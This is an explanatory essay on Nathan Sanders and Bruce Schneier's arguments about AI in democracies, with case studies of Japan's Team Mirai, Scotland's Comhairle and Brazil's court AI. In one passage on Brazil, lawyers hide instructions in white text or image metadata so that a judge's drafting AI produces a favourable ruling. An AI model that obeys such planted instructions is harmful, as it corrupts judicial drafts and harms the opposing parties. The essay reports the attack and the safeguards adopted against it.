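# Nathan E. Sanders on how AI can strengthen democracies, from Japan to Brazil

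## The essays and their central argument

Nathan E. Sanders is a data scientist at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) changes politics and government. He writes mostly with Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard's Kennedy School. They argue that AI can bring more people into democratic politics and give courts, legislatures and newsrooms capacity they lack, provided it assists people and the public has a say in how it works. In November 2025, they acknowledged that most people, judging by the audience at the World Forum on Democracy in Strasbourg, expect AI to leave democracy worse off.

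Sanders has a doctorate in astronomy from Harvard. His Berkman Klein Center profile lists data science work at a film studio, a media company, a biotechnology firm and a publisher, and a science policy fellowship in the Massachusetts legislature. With Matt Victor, who brought legal experience, he founded the Massachusetts Platform for Legislative Engagement (MAPLE), a website where anyone can submit testimony on a state bill and read what others have submitted. Volunteers built the site, and its code is open source, so anyone may read, use and change it. *AI Supports Legislation By the People, For the People*, published in The Renovator, describes a design in which a large language model (LLM) writes readable summaries of bills for residents and summaries of residents' views for legislators. LLMs are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, and today's chatbots run on them. By June 2026,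 according to Hypha's *Transparency on the ballot* (2026), MAPLE had become an initiative of the organisation Partners in Democracy – Education.

MAPLE already contains most of the later argument. A legislator cannot talk with every constituent, so software condenses what constituents write, but people still do the writing and legislators still do the reading. One of the two founders told CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news outlet, that they had seen "how hard it is to get people to mobilize" and what a dispute looks like when some of the parties never state their views in public. Through MAPLE, Sanders has also built the kind of tool he recommends, which is relevant context for his descriptions of other people's tools.

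The main texts appeared within a year of each other. MIT Press published the book, *Rewiring Democracy: How AI Will Transform Our Politics, Government, and Citizenship*, on 21 October 2025. On 23 November the *Guardian* ran Sanders and Schneier's *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* (2025), the most compact survey of the cases. A series of longer case studies in The Renovator, an online newsletter, began on 11 January 2026 with *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026), on Japan. The next four parts covered Switzerland (February), Brazil (May), Scotland (August) and the use of AI in writing a new constitution for the US Virgin Islands (19 September).

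The *Guardian* essay describes four cases. In Japan, the engineer Takahiro Anno used an AI avatar to answer voters' questions, won a seat in the upper house, and now has a party, Team Mirai, that builds software for public participation. In Brazil, courts use AI to distribute cases, do legal research, transcribe hearings and prepare orders for signature. In Germany, a company and a group of students built chatbots that explain the parties' positions. In California, the non-profit news organisation CalMatters uses AI to search politicians' votes, speeches and campaign contributions for anything unusual, which it passes to journalists as a possible story.

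### The argument in steps

Sanders and Schneier draw the general lesson in a few short paragraphs after the cases. Set out in order, it runs like this:

1. Important democratic tasks go undone because too few people are available to do them.
2. A "sufficiently trustworthy" AI can fill the gap.
3. It should assist the people responsible for a task and not replace them.
4. Used in this way, it distributes power and does not concentrate it.
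5. AI magnifies whatever the people behind it want, so the result depends on who controls it.

The essays describe AI as "inherently power-enhancing" and add that it can strengthen authoritarian rule as easily as democracy.

The steps rest on a view of when AI is worth using in government. According to the notes to *When AI Systems Meet Democratic Governance* (2026), an interview on the podcast Social Media and Politics, the test is whether a system surpasses human capacity in speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Speed is how fast it works, scale is how many cases it can take on at once, scope is the range of things it can do, and sophistication is the complexity it can handle. In *Rewiring Democracy*, an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, Sanders used the same four words for the claim that AI enhances power by carrying out one person's command beyond what any one human could manage.

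The *Guardian* cases use only part of this. Sanders and Schneier say that in all four cases, AI does things that people could do perfectly well. It adds speed and scale. That makes the claims modest and fairly easy to check, since the AI's work can be compared with a person's.

### What would count for or against each step

A shortage of people can often be shown by counting, for example, the cases waiting before a court or the reporters a newspaper still employs. *Rewiring Democracy* offers legal help as another example. In an excerpt from the book, Schneier and Sanders wrote that AI was "not yet up to the task" of a lawyer's work, but that people should want it to improve because the price of good representation keeps many from justice. This point has held up well, since they took GPT-4, a model from 2023, as their starting point, and models have become far more capable since then.

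A task that stays undone after AI supplies the capacity to do it would be evidence against this step in the argument. A legislator may ignore constituents because there are too few staff to read their letters, or because ignoring them loses no votes, and an LLM can help only with the staff shortage. Virginia Eubanks (2025), in *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a review of the book for *Nature*, welcomed its practical approach but objected that it shrinks and distorts political challenges "to fit a single solution - AI". The review's standfirst describes the premise that democracy is an information system as thorny. The objection is strong against tools that carry voters' opinions to politicians, because politicians can receive an opinion perfectly and still do nothing. It is weaker against tools for courts, which clearly have a backlog of cases.

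The argument depends heavily on the words "sufficiently trustworthy", but the *Guardian* essay sets no threshold for them. LLMs hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact, and the essay reports that German researchers found this problem in tools for voters. AI systems are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker redirects a system by planting instructions in the material it reads. Schneier told Jacobsen that nobody knows how to solve this with current technology. He answered "Right now we can't" when asked, in effect, whether one can be sure that a system is free of manipulation and trust its output.

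That is an awkward belief for a co-author of this argument, because the two positions are consistent only if trustworthiness depends on the task. A reporter given a false tip about a politician spends some hours checking it, while a voter given a false account of a party's programme may vote on the basis of it and never find out. So each task needs its own evidence, which should compare the system's error rate with that of people doing the same work, including when somebody is trying to trick the system. Errors that the user cannot catch should count most heavily against it.

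In a passage quoted in *Review of Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Sanders and Schneier wrote that they did not expect AIs to replace the people who do the work of government "anytime soon". By June 2026 they sounded less sure of governments' intentions. The White House budget office had disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI across the federal government, 70% more than were on the Biden administration's last list. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), Sanders and Schneier found that these included many plans to hand sensitive government functions to AI.

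It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether AI is helping officials or replacing them. In Brazil's courts, judges still sign the orders that AI has prepared. AI is assisting them if they often rewrite the drafts, but if they sign nearly everything after a glance, it has taken over the decision, even though the judge formally makes it. Outsiders could learn more from how often officials change or reject the output, and how long they spend on it, than from any description of the system.

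The claim that AI spreads power does not follow from the claim that it assists people, because a system that helps a censor also assists a person at work. Whether power spreads depends on who gains most relative to everyone else, and Sanders concedes a lot on this point. Sanders told Jacobsen that the powerful have many advantages in getting their power magnified and that "diffusion is harder". Colleagues in Massachusetts are experimenting with AI that helps groups agree on policy proposals. The ruler of Dubai has promised to use AI for a comprehensive plan of legislation, which an ordinary citizen cannot do, however good the chatbot.

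In *Democracy 2.0*, their summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Sanders and Schneier explain why the advantage is structural and why democracies have it too. A newly elected leader struggles to impose a policy on a large civil service but can easily change the instructions of an AI model that has automated part of it. They point to Ohio, whose government has used AI to revise its whole administrative code and delete millions of outdated or redundant words. A government with other aims could use the same method to remove every clause that burdens business.

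The case for this step is stronger where AI replaces a dependence that already exists. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) suggests that voters may prefer a legislator who drafts bills with a trustworthy AI tool under "exclusive control" to one who relies on a corporation's lobbyists. But a legislator who uses a commercial chatbot has no such control. Most leading chatbots run on proprietary models, whose owners don't disclose how they trained them. The *Guardian* essay calls such systems an unacceptable risk in many democratic settings. The step would gain support if outsiders used these tools to gain ground on incumbents, but would lose that support if incumbents then adopted the same tools with more money and data and widened the gap again.

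### The choice of examples

Sanders and Schneier chose the four cases because they went well, and present them as positive examples. The cases can refute the claim that AI has no good use in a democracy, but not show how common good uses are or whether they outweigh the harms. Adding more successes would not change that.

In their summary for the Next Big Idea Club, the authors acknowledge that they expect some of the uses of AI they list to be one-offs, that some are small in scale and that some "were publicity stunts". They also suspect that governments disclose the uses that officials consider best vetted or least controversial. If so, even a complete reading of the official lists would give too favorable a picture of the technology.

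Their writing on American campaigns comes closest to measuring how common the good uses of AI are, and the findings are not encouraging. In *AI Is Hurting US Politics* (2026), published before the midterm elections, they argued that AI could help candidates listen to voters but found "vanishingly few examples" of candidates using it that way. A month later they reported from campaign finance disclosures that AI was fast becoming an essential tool of politics. So campaigns were buying AI, but rarely to listen to voters, the use that the Japanese case illustrates.

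A sounder test would start with a full inventory, such as the federal list of 3,611 uses, sample from it without regard to outcome, and find out what happened in each case. The results would still have to be weighed against each other, because one system of mass surveillance could outweigh many useful translation services.

### Dictators, engineers and companies

Schneier has also made the opposite case. On 1 October 2026, *Foreign Affairs* published "The AI Autocrat", which he wrote with the political scientist Seva Gunitsky. As Gunitsky (2026) summarises it in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the essay starts from an old problem of dictatorship. A ruler needs police, censors and administrators, but the capable ones are the most dangerous, so rulers tend to choose loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. AI offers rulers a way out of this problem by monitoring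 subordinates or replacing them. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, while the Russian broadcaster RT has replaced some of its news presenters with AI.

This is the *Guardian* argument applied to a different shortage. The same technology serves a democracy that lacks people to do the work and a dictator who lacks people he trusts to do it. The comparison also gives a reason for keeping humans in place that the *Guardian* essay does not, which is that people can refuse. In March 2022 the Russian television editor Marina Ovsyannikova walked onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign, which no generated presenter will do. Needing many people also slows a government down, and some of that delay protects the public.

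Neither escape has worked smoothly so far. Local governments in China began to roll back Zero Trust in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored. Gunitsky and Schneier also argue that automation makes a ruler depend on a few engineers, whom they call "digital praetorians" after the Roman emperors' guard. These engineers can decide what the ruler sees, and the ruler cannot judge their work. Gunitsky adds that most autocracies will have to rent their most advanced systems from abroad.

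So the answer to "who controls it" may include the official who gives the order, the engineers who maintain the system and the company that owns the model. Other researchers would widen the question. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* holds that AI's effects depend heavily on the capacity of existing institutions, the strength of civil society and the way a government adopts the technology. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes AI as a crucial tool of repression that also helps activists to organise and makes corruption harder to hide.

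The best evidence that AI's effects depend on who controls it would be a single tool that produced different results when different groups ran it. Some harms would not vary this way, though. For example, a chatbot that invents a party's position misleads voters even when a well-meaning public body runs it.

The book's prescriptions follow from the concern with control, and the Next Big Idea Club summary gives an example of each. Sanders and Schneier want to reform the technology industry through more transparency and public oversight. They want citizens to resist harmful uses of AI, such as facial recognition for surveillance, and governments to use it responsibly where it helps, such as in translation. They also want to renovate institutions that are unprepared for AI, including rules on political advertising that were written without deepfakes in mind. Schneier told Jacobsen that renovation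 felt the most urgent, and that most of the changes it needs are not specific to AI. The proposed reforms include public AI, meaning models developed under democratic control and offered for public benefit. Their main example is the Swiss model Apertus.

A year after the *Guardian* essay, Schneier (2026) shifted emphasis, arguing in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* that how far AI supports or diminishes human agency depends partly on the technology, "but mostly on the economic system in which it is embedded". Schneier claimed to be able to describe in equal detail how AI could diminish democracy. The later essay's remedies include liability for AI companies, the break-up of technology monopolies and public AI, but Schneier doubted that much of this would happen "as long as money controls politics". The *Guardian* essay had ended more hopefully, suggesting that society will be better off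 if more watchdogs, parties and governments adopt good tools. If Schneier is right about money, the spread of such tools will not be enough, and optimism depends on economic and political reforms that none of the four examples can test.

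## How a Japanese party uses AI to hear from voters

Takahiro Anno was a 33-year-old software engineer with no party, advertising budget or campaign organisation when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. An AI avatar trained on his manifesto answered 8,600 questions on a livestream that ran continuously for seventeen days. He won more than 150,000 votes and came fifth out of 56 candidates. Schneier and Sanders call his method broad listening, which means collecting detailed views from many people and using AI to organise and summarise them for a politician or public body. The avatar did more to inform voters than to collect their views, although a candidate can learn what people wonder about from a log of their questions.

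Anno founded Team Mirai ("mirai" means future) in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, that July. The party received more than 1.5 million votes. In the lower-house election of February 2026, it won nearly four million votes and 11 of the 465 seats, having aimed for five. *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the party's public funding, which depends on election results, rose from roughly $1 million to about $5 million, and that Anno has used some of the money to hire engineers.

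### The AI interviewer

The party picks a topic, sets up a chatbot to ask about it, and posts a link on social media. The chatbot starts with an open question, asks for reasons, and then asks how the answer applies to particular cases. The party publishes each interview anonymously, and an LLM condenses all the interviews on a topic into a list of findings, with citations to individual interviews. Politicians then decide what, if anything, to do with the findings.

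In one forty-minute session, on 18 October 2025, a respondent gave the chatbot about two dozen answers about a bill to shrink the Diet. The chatbot asked whether the Diet should be smaller, why that would bring it closer to the popular will, and what the respondent would think of cutting only the seats filled by proportional representation. The respondent resisted these structural details and said instead that the Diet has to show it can reform itself, and that cutting its own size is a reform everyone can understand. A pollster would have recorded a yes, but the reason for it is more useful to a politician, who might satisfy this voter with some other visible reform.

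By 7 December 2025 the app's dashboard showed more than 8,200 interviews on about fifteen topics and about 5,000 hours of interview time, nearly a third of it on the Diet bill. An AI summary reduced the more than 36,000 messages in that consultation to thirteen findings. The hours are probably inflated. They average 37 minutes per interview, but Schneier and Sanders report that most conversations are short and that not all are sincere. The recorded time for the Diet consultation also averages well over two minutes per message, compared with less than one in the forty-minute session, so the app may be counting time when respondents are doing something else. The number of interviews is a more reliable measure than the hours, including the 8,000 hours that Sanders and Schneier reported in March 2026.

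A year after that session, the size of the Diet was again in dispute. Three parties, including the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), agreed on a plan to cut 31 proportional seats from the lower house. Team Mirai opposed it, as J-CAST News reported in *Anno Opposes Cutting 31 Proportional Seats* (2026). Anno argued that the cut would widen the gap between parties' votes and their seats and make it harder for new parties to emerge. But Team Mirai won its lower-house seats through proportional representation, so it would have had reason to object even without the interviews.

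### The chatbot that files suggestions

In 2024 Anno posted his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to each other's code, and invited the public to edit it. One user suggested public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus, and Anno added the proposal to the manifesto within a day. When Schneier and Sanders asked him for a meaningful change that the system had produced, he gave this example, which predates the chatbot.

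Because GitHub is awkward for people who don't write software, the team built Idobata (roughly, "water-cooler chat"), a chatbot that discusses an idea with a voter and files the change request for them. Anno decides which requests to accept. He accepted 87 changes to the 2024 platform. Version 1.0 of Team Mirai's manifesto received about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of them through the chatbot, and he accepted 348.

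| Route | Suggestions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the chatbot | about 9,500 | 190 | about 2% |
| Made directly | about 200 | 158 | about 80% |
| Total | about 9,700 | 348 | 3.6% |

The 80% is approximate because the 98% is rounded. If the chatbot's true share was 97.5%, people made about 240 suggestions directly and Anno accepted 65% of them. If it was slightly above 98%, he accepted nearly all of them.

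There are innocent explanations for the gap between 2% and 80%. Many chatbot users may have proposed the same change, so accepting one request could satisfy all of them and still leave a low acceptance rate. People who edit a manifesto on GitHub probably know what an acceptable edit looks like, and some may be the party's own volunteers. Some of the changes accepted in 2024 were technical updates with little effect on policy.

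The chatbot supplied more than half of the accepted changes. If most of those 190 came from people who would never have used GitHub, it brought new people into writing the manifesto. The figures don't show whether this happened, because they count suggestions, not people. It would help to know how many people took part, how many had been politically active before, and how many of the accepted changes altered a policy. The chatbot also makes proposals easier to write but not easier to judge, so it adds work for the people who have to read 9,500 requests.

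For the February 2026 election, the party collected more than 6,000 suggestions and 38,000 questions through an app that it advertised as a manifesto that speaks for itself. (Cho Jang-woo's 2026 interview with Anno in HuffPost Korea gives the number of questions as more than 25,000.) The main issue was the consumption tax, which the large parties wanted to cut. Team Mirai reviewed dozens of suggestions on it and kept its position of leaving the tax alone, introducing a child tax credit and lowering social insurance contributions. The party treats voters' input as advice, so it was free to do this, but voters can't tell from the manifesto whether their advice made any difference.

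### The bill tracker and the Action Board

The Gikai ("assembly") app has a page for each bill before the Diet. AI summarises the bill and its likely effects, links to news reports and answers users' questions. The party adds its own position if it has one. It reported 440,000 views in the two days after the app's release in October 2025. Users can comment on bills, and Anno told Cho that the party had used these comments in Diet questions and obtained government answers that shifted policy, but he did not give an example.

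An app that explains a bill next to one party's opinion of it could easily slant the explanation in that party's favor. The code is open source, though, and Anno told Sanders and Schneier that the LDP had agreed to use both Gikai and Marumie, Team Mirai's tool for publishing political finances. If the LDP does so, outsiders can compare how the two rival parties' versions of Gikai describe the same bill.

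The Action Board gives supporters points and a leaderboard ranking for reposting the party's content, putting up posters or handing out flyers. By late November 2025 it had recorded more than 240,000 actions by 19,000 users, and before the February election it was recording about 100,000 a day. The board adds scoring to ordinary campaigning, and the Democratic Party for the People has launched its own. Users also earn points for policy suggestions, so they have a reason to submit one even if they don't care about the policy.

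### The party in parliament

Team Mirai now has twelve members in the Diet. Anno and the LDP's Masaaki Taira lead a cross-party study group on AI and democracy. In July 2026 the group presented proposals from seven parties to the heads of both houses, including remote attendance and AI support for lawmaking. By late October the LDP had drafted its own proposal to let members bring tablets into the chamber, according to J-CAST News's *Anno Reacts to the LDP's Tablet Plan* (2026).

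The party's progress toward its own targets is more modest than the essays' account of how it listens to voters would suggest. It publishes the targets online, and the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reviewed the 30 October update, one month into the quarter, in *Team Mirai Publishes Its Party Goals* (2026). The party had collected and published 2,741 of the 10,000 public comments it wanted by the end of December, slightly behind schedule. It had held none of the 20 planned discussion events. It also aimed to complete a full cycle of hearing from the public and revising its policy for every top-priority bill of the session, and had not yet done so for any of them. But it had completed that cycle for two topics, unemployment caused by AI and AI-enabled cyberattacks, and submitted proposals on both to the government.

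On 22 October Anno conceded that the party had shown the public how opinions come in and what it decides, but that everything in between remained a "black box". He promised to publish videos of the internal meetings where the party decides how to vote on bills. Members' offices must also document cases in which they influenced the government, under strict rules for what counts. A minister or official must commit to something specific that the government had not already announced, or the result must appear in a document such as a budget request or a resolution attached to a bill. The office must also match a summary of the AI interviews to the passage in the Diet debate where the member used it. Cases that meet these rules would provide the evidence that the manifesto figures lack. At the end of October the party had not yet judged any of the offices' targets.

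### Why people voted for Team Mirai

The essays describe both the tools and the election result, but they don't show that the tools caused the result. Independent analysis points to the consumption tax. Prices were voters' main worry, most parties were competing over how far to cut the tax, and Team Mirai was the only one to reject a cut outright. The Blavatnik School of Government's *A confidence vote that reshaped Japanese politics* attributes the party's gains to this position and to its constructive tone. Anno gave the same explanation on election night, suggesting that Team Mirai may have been the only option for voters who opposed the cuts.

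Jiji Press' exit poll report, *25 Pct of Nonpartisan Voters Back LDP in Proportional Representation* (2026), put Team Mirai fourth among voters without a party allegiance, with 11.4%. That result is consistent with the party winning support by offering something other parties did not, regardless of its software. Four million people voted for Team Mirai, but its AI interviewer had held only a little over 8,000 interviews two months earlier, so most of its voters cannot have spoken to it. The tools may still have helped indirectly, by winning attention or by giving Anno the confidence to keep an unpopular position after hearing from voters. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the party's voters whether they had used the tools and what decided their vote.

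### Bias, fatigue and automated plebiscites

People who spend forty minutes discussing the size of parliament with a chatbot are not typical voters, and an LLM may distort what they tell it. Anno accepts both points. He says he does not count the responses as votes but uses them to learn about a range of views he would otherwise miss. This addresses part of the problem, because an argument can be worth hearing even if the person making it is unusual. But if older or rural voters rarely use the tools, their views will be missing too, and Anno will have no way of noticing.

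Another weakness is that one person can post many comments on Gikai. Anno told Cho that the party plans to prevent this by linking the app to My Number, Japan's national identity system. Identity checks would stop one person from posing as many, but they might also deter people who are willing to criticise a policy only anonymously.

The essays on Team Mirai do not report any controlled test of the AI interviewer. The closest experimental support comes from Schneier and Sanders's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025), which mentions that in some research, AI has matched or beaten people at helping others find common ground. But that task involves people who disagree with each other, while the interviewer talks to one person at a time. A fair test would randomly assign respondents to the chatbot, a human interviewer or a written form, then ask them whether the summary reflected their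 view. Anyone can already do a rougher check by comparing a sample of the published sessions with the thirteen findings.

Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's digital minister, helped to establish vTaiwan, a consultation process outside government, and then built Join, its successor inside government. Both inspired Anno. After visiting Taiwan, he reported that use of Join had shrunk, and that the platform had lost its best-known champion and its engineering support when Tang left office. He concluded that such tools must run automatically and survive without a charismatic leader. He also thinks people tire of taking part unless they see politicians act on what they said.

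Team Mirai does not yet meet the first of these conditions. Anno is the party's leader and public face, and in late 2025 he was still the interviewer's lead engineer. The open-source code would remain available without him, as Join's would, but someone would still have to maintain it. As for fatigue, in 2024 he could show a voter an accepted change within a day. The party has accepted 2% of chatbot suggestions, so most people who make one will never see it adopted, and a good explanation of why the party said no may matter more to them.

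In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, David Altman (2026), a political scientist at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, worries that AI could make it too easy for citizens to force a vote on a law. He studies popular initiatives and referendums, which give citizens this power, and regards them as safety valves for public discontent. AI can draft the proposal, organise the collection of signatures and tailor the persuasion, which could make votes cheaper and more frequent while deliberation and civil society wither. He imagines a case in 2029 in which hidden backers use AI to whip up support for mass deportations, get a legally flawless initiative onto the ballot within weeks and win with 58% of the vote. Every vote is real, but the country falls into a constitutional crisis.

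The argument depends on the idea that the old obstacles were useful. Collecting signatures by hand is slow, but it forces campaigners to build an organisation and gives opponents time to respond. Team Mirai's tools do not trigger binding votes, and an interviewer that asks people for their reasons is closer to what Altman calls "Augmented Deliberation" than to the "Automated Plebiscites" he fears. His point still applies to the volume of suggestions, because a group that wanted to steer the manifesto could use AI to generate thousands of plausible ones, and a small staff would struggle to tell them from sincere ones. He recommends watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms.

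### Listening and broadcasting

Scotland's version, Comhairle (Gaelic for "advice" or "council"), puts more checks between what voters say and how it is summarized. The open-source platform comes from CrownShy, a company founded by the astrophysicist Stuart Lynn. It combines two chatbots with existing tools such as Polis, which looks for agreement among people with different views. One chatbot answers participants' questions from approved sources, which leaves some power with whoever approves them. The other interviews participants after they have seen what other people think, and turns their answers into short claims. Participants can edit, approve or delete these claims before anyone else sees them, so they can correct distorted summaries.

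The Scottish government funded the work through a public technology competition and has a permanent licence to use the software. It has reason to try something new, because only 16% of residents had responded to a consultation in the past few years and 10% had engaged with a public meeting, according to Sanders and Schneier's essay on Scotland. In April 2026 CrownShy and the think tank Demos began consulting more than 1,000 residents of South Staffordshire, in England, about a local housing plan. The council still writes the plan, so the test is whether the consultation changes its draft. A licence does not guarantee that there will be engineers to maintain the software, and a lack of engineers caused problems for Join. Lynn hopes that paying clients will fund maintenance and free use by communities.

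AI is also helping to write a new constitution in the US Virgin Islands, where the task is harder. The territory's sixth constitutional convention opened in January 2025, and a referendum is due in 2027. According to *Constituting self determination* (2026), a study from the University of Malta's Islands and Small States Institute, the US Congress rejected an earlier attempt because it gave special rights to particular groups. Most of the nearly 700 residents surveyed supported the convention, but few knew much about it, according to the University of Michigan's *Report finds most support V.I. Constitutional Convention, despite low public awareness*. Software can record residents' views only if they know about the consultation, and even full local agreement would not remove a conflict with the US Constitution.

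American campaigns mostly use AI to send messages out. In *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?* (2025), Schneier and Sanders were still waiting for a candidate to do with AI what Barack Obama did with social media in 2008, but campaign professionals had found more routine uses. In a survey covered by Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 59% used it to draft copy and 53% to generate advertising material, but only 23% to target voters. The Democratic research group American Bridge used it to vet about 250 Republican candidates, according to The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*.

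Incentives explain much of this. Sending fundraising emails faster brings in money within days, while interviewing thousands of voters produces demands that somebody has to read and answer. Campaigns can also keep quiet about using AI for emails, but they have to publicize a chatbot if they want voters to talk to it. In September 2026, Sanders and Schneier examined disclosures of AI spending and found that candidates said little about how they used the tools. They cited a Pew survey in which more than 70% of Americans said they would think less of a candidate who used AI to help write a speech. Americans were also about twice as likely as Japanese people to be more worried than excited about AI in daily life.

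## How Brazil uses AI in courts, lawmaking and scrutiny of officials

Brazil's courts had 80.6 million pending cases at the end of 2024, or about 38 for every 100 inhabitants, compared with fewer than three in Europe, according to *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025). This is the yearbook of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees every court except the Supreme Court. The average judge closed 2,389 cases in 2024, about ten per working day and more than nine times as many as a European judge, but still had 4,300 pending. Sanders and Schneier argue that democracies lack people for important work, and these courts appear to be an example.

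The number of new court cases rose 61%, from about 25.3 million in 2009 to 40.7 million in 2025, while the number of judges rose 18%, according to Campos (2026) in *Data Venia*, a newspaper column on the courts. Fewer than 8% of cases settle, according to Ferrari (2025) in *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI*.

Sanders and Schneier put the cost of running the courts at about 1.6% of GDP, plus 2.5% to 3% for payments the government owes after losing lawsuits. The CNJ puts the running cost lower, at R$146.5 billion in 2024, or 1.2% of GDP, and the courts collected a little over half of that in revenue. Spending reached a record R$164 billion in 2025, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Gastos do Judiciário batem recorde e chegam a R$ 164 bilhões* (2026). AI may have made the courts faster, but it has not reduced their total cost.

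### Where AI enters a case

AI can be involved at nearly every stage of a court case, though no single system handles a case from start to finish. When a lawyer files a claim, software helps assign it to a judge, looks for duplicates and groups it with similar cases that the court can consider together. Later, AI tools search for relevant law, transcribe the hearing and draft an order for the judge to sign. In 2023 The Brazilian Report counted at least 66 AI systems in the courts. By September 2025 there were more than 140, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2025).

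When many appeals raise the same legal question, Brazil's Supreme Court can decide it once and have lower courts apply the answer. Its AI tool VitórIA groups cases by subject to help the court find such questions. Another tool, Victor, identifies appeals on questions the court has already taken up, so that the court can send them back to the lower courts.

MarIA, the court's first generative AI tool, came out of a public call in which 23 organisations presented solutions. It reportedly runs on models from Google and OpenAI, which makes the court dependent on proprietary systems. *Prestação de Contas da Gestão* (STF e CNJ, 2025), the Supreme Court president's report on his two-year term, lists three initial functions: drafting the standard summary that accompanies a ruling, drafting the account of the facts and arguments in an appeal, and making a first analysis of "reclamações", complaints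 that another authority has disregarded the Supreme Court's rulings. The court received 6,319 of these complaints in the first half of 2025, 38% more than a year earlier.

### Who decides when a judge signs a draft

Sanders and Schneier write that AI "is not making judicial decisions" in Brazil, and the rules prohibit it from doing so. The CNJ's first rules on AI, issued in 2020 before courts had chatbots that could draft a ruling, set out ethical principles and discouraged using AI to suggest decisions in criminal cases. Resolution 615, which the council approved in February 2025, requires human supervision, sorts AI systems into low and high risk, and provides for regular audits. Judges may use AI to write drafts but may not delegate the decision to it.

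Judges' use of AI varies much more than the rules suggest. For *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, Galf (2026) interviewed judges and their assistants about how they work. Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a judge in São Paulo, reads and decides the case before asking Claude for a draft based on earlier rulings. He refuses to discuss the merits with the chatbot beforehand because he thinks that would bias him. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, also in São Paulo, uses Gemini with a long general prompt that contains his usual positions. He does an initial analysis of complex cases himself, but in repetitive ones he sometimes enters only the general prompt, and then he and his staff check the result against the case file and correct it.

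Dezem's method fits the essay's description, but Corcioli's method for repetitive cases is harder to classify. The AI system proposes an outcome, and people decide whether to keep it. Corcioli insists that they check everything, and the prompt contains his own views, so this is far from blind delegation. But someone who starts from a finished draft may miss an argument it leaves out, and the courts most need to save time on repetitive cases.

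Assistants prepared drafts for Brazilian judges long before AI, and the courts have about fifteen staff for every judge. An AI draft is therefore best compared with an assistant's draft, each with the review it normally gets. Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge in Guarulhos, told Galf that she knows each assistant's weaknesses and where to look harder, whereas AI text can seem good but be invented. She encourages her staff to avoid it.

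Some offices do not review drafts carefully. One assistant told Galf that a colleague had become much more productive with AI but also made more errors, which their superior did not catch. The assistant had also seen a ruling that named witnesses who had never been part of the case. The court corrected it only after one of the parties objected. That party had a lawyer and a reason to read closely, so errors in less contested cases may well go uncorrected.

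Some lawyers have also tried to manipulate the tools by hiding instructions in white text or image metadata, hoping that a judge's AI system would read them and produce a favourable draft. Schneier says nobody knows how to prevent this kind of attack, known as prompt injection. In June 2026 the CNJ approved a protocol of safeguards against it.

The Minas Gerais court's AI tool records which judge used it, in which case and with what prompts. If the court compared the tool's drafts with the signed rulings, it could measure how often judges change the outcome and how often they sign the draft unchanged. But an assistant in the state told Galf that their office still uses ChatGPT without telling anyone, and the comparison would miss those rulings. Judges must tell their court if they pay for a private tool, but they need not mention AI in the ruling. Only 5.5% systematically disclose their use,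 according to CNJ data in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026). Litigants therefore usually can't tell whether to look for the kind of error that AI makes.

### Has AI reduced the backlog?

The essay's main evidence of success is that the Supreme Court's backlog fell in 2025 to its lowest level in 33 years. This is correct, and the court's own statistics, *Prestação Jurisdicional*, show 18,760 pending cases on 30 June 2025. But the court attributes the drop to the unit that manages precedents, the staff who screen appeals and the work of the justices, and does not mention AI.

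AI may still have helped. Victor works on appeals, and the number of pending appeals has fallen by about a third since the end of 2021, while cases that begin in the Supreme Court have fallen by only 8%. But better screening by staff would produce the same pattern. An appeal sent back to a lower court also leaves the Supreme Court's count, even if the dispute continues.

The Supreme Court is also unrepresentative of the rest of the system, which has more than 4,000 times as many pending cases. The backlog in Brazil's other superior courts grew by 6.4% in 2024.

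A backlog should change by the number of new cases minus the number closed. The official figures do not quite add up:

| Courts and period | New cases | Closed cases | New minus closed | Reported change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All courts except the Supreme Court, 2024 | 39.4 million | 44.8 million | −5.4 million | −3.5 million |
| Supreme Court, first half of 2025 | 41,084 | 42,089 | −1,005 | −1,983 |

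Reopened cases could explain why the national backlog fell by less than expected, and corrections to the records could explain a fall smaller or larger than expected. Both backlogs fell, but exactly how much is uncertain.

National figures for 2025 are less complete. Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026) reports that Edson Fachin, who heads both the Supreme Court and the CNJ, cited 75 million cases in June 2026. If he meant pending cases, the backlog had fallen by another 5.6 million since the end of 2024. With 40.7 million new cases, the courts would have had to close about 46 million in 2025 to reduce it that much. CNJ's *Monitoramento da Estratégia Nacional do Poder Judiciário* (2026) reports a much smaller gap, with 30.8 million cases resolved and 29.9 million received, but these figures track a target that excludes roughly a quarter of new cases.

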